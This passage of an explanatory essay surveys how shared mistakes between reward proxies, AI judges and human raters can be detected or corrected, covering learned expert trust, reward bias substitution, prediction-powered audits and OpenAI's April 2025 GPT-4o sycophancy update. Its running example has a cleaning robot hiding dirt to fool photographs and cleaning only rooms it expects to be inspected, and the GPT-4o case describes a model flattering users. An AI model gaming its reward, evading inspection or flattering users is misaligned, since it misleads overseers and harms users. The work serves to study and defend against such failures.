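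| | Proxy reward | Conflict if the policy rarely hides dirt | Conflict if the policy often hides dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 0.25 | 1.17 |
| Hide the dirt | 10 | 2.34 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2.09 | 0.68 |
| Average | | 1.56 | 0.78 |

Liu and colleagues used thresholds between 1.4 and 1.6 for the average score in their safety experiment. The first policy's average would exceed all but the highest of these. The second policy's average would fall well below all of them, and its lowest conflict score is for hiding the dirt, the behaviour that the proxy misjudges most. Even when the method flags the problem, the check helps only if the person inspects the room.

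Comparisons of automated judges show the same limit. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, when two language-model judges disagreed about an answer, people disagreed about it more often too, so the judges' disagreement was a useful sign of a difficult case. But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and looking for disagreements can't reveal those shared errors.

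Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper type of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

These methods save effort by not checking cases where the signals agree. Multitask Inverse Reward Design similarly produces a more confident reward estimate when its two sources agree. Both make sensible use of limited human attention if shared mistakes are rare, but neither can show that they are rare.

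### Learning which experts to trust

With more than two sources, a learner can try to work out which of them are reliable. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α to the Bradley-Terry model for each expert k:

P(expert k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(α_k · (R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose the learned reward R scores A 2 points higher than B. An expert with a trust value of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with a value of 0 chooses at random, and one with a value of −1 chooses A 12% of the time. Training fits the reward and the trust values together. If an expert consistently gives reversed answers, the method can flip them back and learn from them.

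The identification problem reappears here, because changing the sign of R and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same. The comparisons therefore fit a correct reward with three reliable experts just as well as the opposite reward with three unreliable ones. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two by starting training with equal trust in all experts and equal reward for all behaviours. The first update then follows the majority, and later updates increase trust in the experts who agree with the majority.

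They tested this on simulated experts whose answers were reliable, random or adversarial (systematically reversed). They tested each group of four in 200 runs with different random seeds.

| Group of experts | Runs that learned the correct reward |
|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% |

In the last group, the method learned the reversed reward, treated the three adversarial experts as reliable and flipped the answers of the reliable one. In tests of every possible mixture of ten experts, the method learned the correct reward about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and it failed when adversarial experts were the majority.

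Learning how much to trust each expert can help a lot when the majority is reliable. In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, one of the four experts was adversarial. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time with learned trust, but almost never when training treated all the experts equally. In a walking task with little feedback, replacing an expert who answered at random with an adversarial one usually improved results, since reversed answers still contain information. When adversarial experts dominated, more feedback did not bring the usual improvement.

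An adversarial expert reverses every comparison, whereas most shared mistakes affect only some. The formula shows what could happen in a milder case. Suppose most raters judge rooms from photographs and one inspects them, and the learned reward follows the majority. The photograph raters agree with it in 95% of comparisons. The inspector objects to hidden dirt and so agrees in only 80%. If all the reward gaps are the same size, the best-fitting trust value is proportional to

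log(share of agreements / share of disagreements)

The trust value is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, for the photograph raters and log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for the inspector. The inspector gets less than half as much trust as the photograph raters, despite being the only rater with the information needed to correct them. If hidden dirt is so common that the inspector agrees in only 40% of comparisons, the inspector's trust value becomes negative, and the method flips all the inspector's judgements.

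When most sources share an error, learned trust can therefore count against a correct minority. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing the signal from a dissenting source could also override valid preferences where people's values differ. They suggest that future work could use outside evidence to determine the sign of the reward.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had changed the weights of training signals, and several checks missed the fault.

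The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

By this account, the primary reward opposed the flattery that the ratings encouraged, so the training problem was not purely a shared mistake. A different weight can solve this kind of problem, as in the highway example where the human feedback contradicted the proxy.

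Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. Both results favoured a release, but they missed the sycophancy for different reasons. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so the offline results contained little information about it. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to do well on them.

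Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable evaluations and tests and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The testers were a minority with relevant evidence, although they hadn't identified the fault precisely. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and their tests did not explicitly cover sycophancy.

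The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Over the following two days, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. User feedback therefore had some value as a warning, even though the small A/B tests had looked favourable.

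OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. The account gives no measurements of how much each change contributed, so it supports the general explanation better than any claim about the thumbs-up reward alone.

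### When a correction passes its test

A developer who finds a bias may correct the reward and test it on a fixed set of answers, called an audit set. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (ICML, 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues show that this test can't establish whether the correction worked. Training on the corrected reward may lead the policy to exploit a different bias instead. They call this reward bias substitution.

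The proof uses answers with three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the proxy is the sum of all three. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated, and the correction does what the developer intended.

The effect of training depends on the reference policy. In this model, training with a KL penalty shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore lowers the policy's average confidence by the correlation between length and confidence, divided by β (a negative correlation raises it). The true reward changes in the same way, through the correlation between length and quality. The table shows four reference policies with β = 1.

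| Outcome of the correction | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The audit set, the proxy, the correction and the true reward are the same in all four cases, so an evaluator cannot use any score calculated from the audit set to tell the outcomes apart, even if they know the true reward of every answer in it. This differs from the identification problem, where the true reward is unknown, because here the evaluator may know the true reward but measure it on the wrong answers.

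The theorem requires the audit set to differ from the reference policy's own answers. If the audit answers come from that policy and β is known, an evaluator can reweight them to estimate what training will do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the reference policy rarely gives.

Lamparth and colleagues also demonstrated substitution in practice. They trained a small Llama model with a separate reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (pieces of words). They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ.

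| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal a problem. But the model became more confident while getting more trivia questions wrong. Training without the penalty barely changed either measure, so the penalty caused the change. The estimate for the strongest penalty is imprecise (95% interval 29% to 52%), and the drop at λ = 4 is within the margin of error. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score answers without hedges as confident. If human raters also favour confident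 answers, correcting the length bias could push the policy towards a mistake that both sources share.

A published length correction had a similar problem when it was retested on five reward models. Over all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a system that picks the best answer compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of those four, the correlation with length was stronger than before.

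Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success. Twelve reported a better policy but did not report whether other biases had changed. Lamparth and colleagues propose that developers use both the original and the corrected reward to train a policy or select answers, starting from at least two different reference policies, and then measure the change in true reward and in features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They also propose reporting the spread of the reward scores, because halving every score leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.

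Lamparth and colleagues proved that measuring true reward and other features can distinguish the four outcomes, but only for the features the developer measures. The developer also needs a way to estimate true reward, and they recommend a judge that doesn't use the same specification as the reward being tested. If the judge also overrates confident answers, its estimates may show a gain in true reward when there was a loss, making a harmful substitution look like a success with a side effect.

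## What information can correct a shared mistake

An observation can expose a shared mistake only if it would come out differently without the mistake. In the cleaning-robot example, the photographs look the same whether the robot cleaned the room or hid the dirt, so they can't change a 90% chance that it cleaned, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose an inspector who lifts the rug reports dirt in 95% of the rooms that have it there and 5% of the rooms that don't. A report of dirt is then 19 times as likely if the robot hid the dirt as if it cleaned, so the odds become 9 to 19, or a 32% chance that it cleaned. A second independent inspection with the same result lowers the chance to about 2%.

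### Learning from a few trusted labels

Trusted labels are a small set of judgements known to be free of the mistake in question. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, studied when having many proxy judgements can reduce the number of trusted labels needed for training. Proxy judgements can also come from people. In the paper's example, an experienced doctor supplies a few prescriptions and student doctors supply many. Two patients in their twenties have headaches every morning. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour, and orders a blood test.

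Pooling all the prescriptions would produce a policy close to the students', because the students wrote far more of them. Zhu and colleagues instead give four conditions under which the students' data are useful. A doctor's "response" here means how likely the doctor is to give each possible answer.

1. The student gives two patients the same response exactly when the experienced doctor would also give those two patients the same response.
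2. The student gives every response in the experienced doctor's repertoire to some patient, though perhaps to the wrong one.
3. A short list of D numbers is enough to specify any response that either doctor gives.
4. If the student's responses to two patients are similar, the experienced doctor's responses to them differ by at most a fixed multiple of that difference.

Medical training makes the first two conditions plausible for a student doctor. They are less plausible for crowd workers with no medical background.

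Under these conditions, training can proceed in two stages. The first stage uses the students' data to learn how to group patients and how to write out each response. The second stage keeps both fixed and uses the trusted labels only to learn which response belongs to which group. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of trusted labels that guarantees an error below ε then grows as (1/ε)^(D+2). Without the proxy data, D is replaced by the much larger dimension of a general-purpose representation of the text. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of labels by 16 if the dimension is 2, and by about 4 million if it is 20. Both theorems give a sufficient number of labels, so they don't prove that learning without the proxy takes that many. They also assume that the first stage has found its components exactly.

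The student can be wrong about every patient and still meet the conditions, as long as the student's responses group patients correctly and don't miss a distinction between them. Suppose the student also prescribes painkillers for evening headaches that really do come from stress. The same prescription then corresponds to two different correct responses, and the second stage can't tell which one applies. A camera whose pictures look the same for a clean room and one with hidden dirt has the same defect, and trusted labels can't repair a policy whose only input is those pictures.

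Some trusted labels are necessary in any case, because even unlimited proxy data can lead only to the best policy for the proxy, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Their conference poster includes an example that meets the conditions, in which the proxy is made by dividing the true policy's log-probabilities by 5. This spreads probability more evenly across the answers but keeps them in the correct order, so the example doesn't test the method on a proxy that misranks answers.

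### Auditing an average

Sometimes a designer only needs to know how well the current policy performs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct a proxy's average with a small audit:

estimate = average proxy score on the unaudited items − average of (proxy score − trusted label) on the audited items

Suppose the proxy passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and also 80% of a random sample of 200 that people audit. The trusted labels from the audit pass only 62% of the sample. Subtracting this 18-point difference from the proxy's 80% pass rate on all the answers gives a corrected estimate of 62%. The trusted labels alone would give the same estimate, but if the proxy's only errors are passing bad answers, including it narrows the 95% confidence interval from ±6.7 to ±5.4 percentage points.

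Now suppose the auditors share most of the proxy's error and pass 77% of the sample. The correction is only 0.03, so the estimate is 0.77 although only 62% of the answers are good. A larger shared error also makes the wrong estimate look more precise. The interval's width depends mainly on how much the difference between proxy and label varies, and auditors who share the mistake nearly always agree with the proxy, so the interval shrinks to about ±2.5 points.

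The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only relative to the human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to correct a language-model judge of ranking quality, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly treats the human label as the truth. Neither correction would remove an error in the human labels.

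The audited items must also be representative of the rest. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show that if the chance of an item being labelled depends on the unseen outcome itself, every method they tried is biased, including an analysis of the trusted labels alone. Similarly, an audit that covers only cases where the proxy and the raters disagree can't measure how often both are wrong together, so the sample needs to include randomly chosen cases where they agree. Song and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to train the proxy and to audit it, because the proxy's errors then look smaller than they are. In their house-price data, the resulting confidence intervals were too narrow.

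A poor proxy can make the basic estimate less precise than one that uses only the labels. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, chosen from the data, that reduces the proxy's influence when its scores are uninformative, so using the proxy is essentially never worse than ignoring it. This protects against a noisy proxy, but a proxy that shares the auditors' mistake looks informative and keeps a high weight.

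### How many trusted labels an audit can save

Trusted labels are expensive, so a designer would like to replace most of them with verdicts from a cheap judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best correction can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. This limit holds however many verdicts the judge supplies.

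The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true ones. A correction can make each trusted label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the audit above, with labels free of the error, ρ² is about 0.41, so 200 labels can do the work of at most about 340. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's success rate. The formula then gives a maximum of 2.

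A judge that often agrees with the truth doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are good and a judge passes 95% of answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time, and its pass rate matches the share of good answers, but it saves no labels because its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below 2, and often well below it, except when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts helped a little. Larger savings are possible when judging a task is easier than doing it. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. The same limits apply to crowd workers who stand in for experts.

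Each model also needs its own audit. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets those 80 right and 10 more. When marked against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because their extra correct answers count as errors. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversed ranking always occurs when the models get right every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right. The judge overrates A by 10 points and B by none, so a correction measured on A would be wrong for B. A policy also changes during training, so an audit of an early version isn't reliable for a later one.

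### Sources with different evidence

In some of Song and colleagues' examples, the trusted labels come from a different kind of measurement than the predictions do. Environmental scientists correct predictions based on satellite images with field surveys, and medical researchers correct predictions based on health records with laboratory tests. A surveyor can see a forest that a cloud hides from the satellite, so a field survey is a much stronger check than having a second person look at the same image.

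*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws a similar distinction between language-model judges. An ordinary judge bases its verdict on an answer and a fixed set of supplied material. Other judges do their own checks, such as running a program or opening a log, which may reveal an error that the supplied material doesn't show.

Inspection takes time, but a designer needn't inspect every run. In the robot example, equal weights on the proxy and the photograph scores give 9.5 for hiding the dirt and 8 for cleaning. Suppose someone inspects a random share k of the rooms and replaces the combined scores there with inspection scores of 2 for hiding and 10 for cleaning. Hiding then averages 9.5 − 7.5k and cleaning averages 8 + 2k, so cleaning scores higher once k exceeds about 0.16, and inspecting one room in six is enough. But if the robot can tell which rooms will be inspected, training can teach it to clean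 those and hide the dirt in the others. Training may also lead it to hide dirt where the inspector doesn't look.

Delayed outcomes can reveal problems that nobody could see at the time, as with the marketplace customers in *RLHS* whose satisfaction fell once they saw the result. Outcomes are usually noisy because they have many causes, but averaging can remove noise. Suppose that a complaint record a week later measures the true reward without bias but with a standard deviation of 20 points, far more than the 8-point gap between cleaning and hiding. With 50 outcomes for each behaviour, the standard error of the difference is 4 points, half the size of the gap. However, this correction requires a wait, during which the policy may have changed, and some harms never appear in the record. For example, customers won't complain about missing a better product if they never learn of it.

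Raters can also record their own judgement before they see a model's answer. This avoids the extra shared errors that Shi and colleagues found among assisted raters, but loses the accuracy those raters gained when the model was right. It also doesn't correct misconceptions the raters already had. For example, a rater who doesn't know that morning headaches can be serious will prescribe painkillers whether or not a model suggests them.

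### Modelling a common cause

With several sources, a designer can try to estimate the errors they share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on an answer's true quality and on confounders, which are other features, such as length, that influence several judges at once. The method looks for patterns in how the scores vary together, treats one pattern as quality and the others as confounders, and weights the judges accordingly.

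Suppose four judges respond equally to quality, a pattern of (1, 1, 1, 1). Two of them overrate long answers and two underrate them, a pattern of (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the patterns judge by judge and adding the results gives zero, so the patterns are orthogonal. Zhao and colleagues prove that the method can separate patterns that meet this condition. If all four judges overrate long answers equally, both patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1), and we can recover only the sum of quality and length from the scores. More generally, the patterns can't be orthogonal if every judge's score rises with both quality and length. The proof still holds for small departures from orthogonality. In simulation, an extra adjustment for larger departures improved the estimates when the patterns overlapped but made them slightly worse when they didn't.

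The method also needs a rule for choosing which pattern represents quality. The usual rule is to choose the strongest pattern, which will be length if all the judges respond more to length than to quality. Another is to choose the pattern spread most evenly across the judges, but a bias they all share is spread evenly too. A third is to compare the patterns with a small set of human ratings, but that again requires trusted labels.

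A second version of the method sorts answers into four types, according to whether they are good or bad and whether the confounder is present. It needs three groups of judges whose scores are independent of one another once the type is fixed.

Zhao and colleagues tested these methods with panels of 11 to 20 language models on twelve datasets. On all six datasets of ratings, the first version had a lower error than every other method of combining the scores. The largest reduction compared with majority voting was 26.8%, but on that dataset the error was about 9% lower than with simple averaging. On five of the other six datasets, one of the two versions was the most accurate method, but which one varied. On one set of human preferences, the second version was right 69.5% of the time, majority voting 62.6% and the first version 54.3%. The wrong version can therefore be less accurate than majority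 voting, and a designer needs some trusted labels to choose between the two.

Modelling a common cause is much harder with just one proxy and one person. Their scores provide only two variances and one covariance, but even a simple model with one quality factor and one confounder has six unknowns: each source's response to each factor (four) and each source's own noise (two). So many combinations of quality and confounder fit the scores equally well.

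### Staying uncertain when the sources agree

A designer without better evidence can still avoid treating agreement as proof. In the earlier example, a learner starts with even odds on whether cleaning or hiding is better, and assumes each source is right 80% of the time. This version adds a 10% chance of a common fault that makes every source favour hiding, whatever the truth. The table shows how confident the learner should be that hiding is better when all the sources favour it.

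| Sources that agree | If they are independent | With a 10% chance of a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 66% |

Once three sources agree, agreement from more sources makes the learner less confident. Ten independent sources that are each 80% accurate would all be right only 11% of the time, so when ten sources agree, a shared fault becomes a likely explanation.

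Trusted checks on a random sample of cases where the two sources agree can show whether 10% is the correct figure, which the sources' reports alone can't. If 200 such checks find no shared mistake, the rate of shared mistakes among these cases is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

Remaining uncertain can stop an agent from doing something useful. Suppose an action that both sources favour gains 10 points if they are right and loses 50 if they share a mistake, while doing nothing scores 0. At a 5% chance of a shared mistake, acting gains 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 points on average, which an agent that refuses gives up. At a 20% chance, acting loses 2 points on average, so refusing is better. A trusted check before acting avoids the 50-point loss, so at a 5% chance it is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 2.5 points. A penalty for leaving the reference policy has a similar drawback,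 since it discourages good new behaviour as well as bad.

### Whether any label is good enough

The main objection to relying on trusted labels is that any label could be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgement is an unreliable gold standard because annotators often disagree and have biases, such as deferring to apparent authority and overlooking misinformation.

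A label only has to be free of the mistake the designer wants to correct. An inspector who gives every room 3 points too many still ranks cleaning above hiding. In the audit example, suppose the auditors don't share the proxy's bias toward certain bad answers, but mislabel 5% of all answers at random. On average, they pass 60.8% of the answers instead of 62%. The corrected estimate is off by about 1 point, compared with 18 for the uncorrected proxy.

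This reply requires some idea of what the mistake is and why the new labels would lack it. A designer can sometimes test whether the labels lack it by creating cases with known answers, for example by putting dirt under the rug in 50 rooms and counting how often the auditors find it. Auditors who miss most of the dirt can't help correct this mistake, however accurate they are on other rooms. The answers don't depend on anyone's judgement, because the designer put the dirt there. But the designer can plant only the problems they have thought of, and if they wrote both the proxy and the raters' instructions, the test may omit the same problems that the proxy and instructions do.
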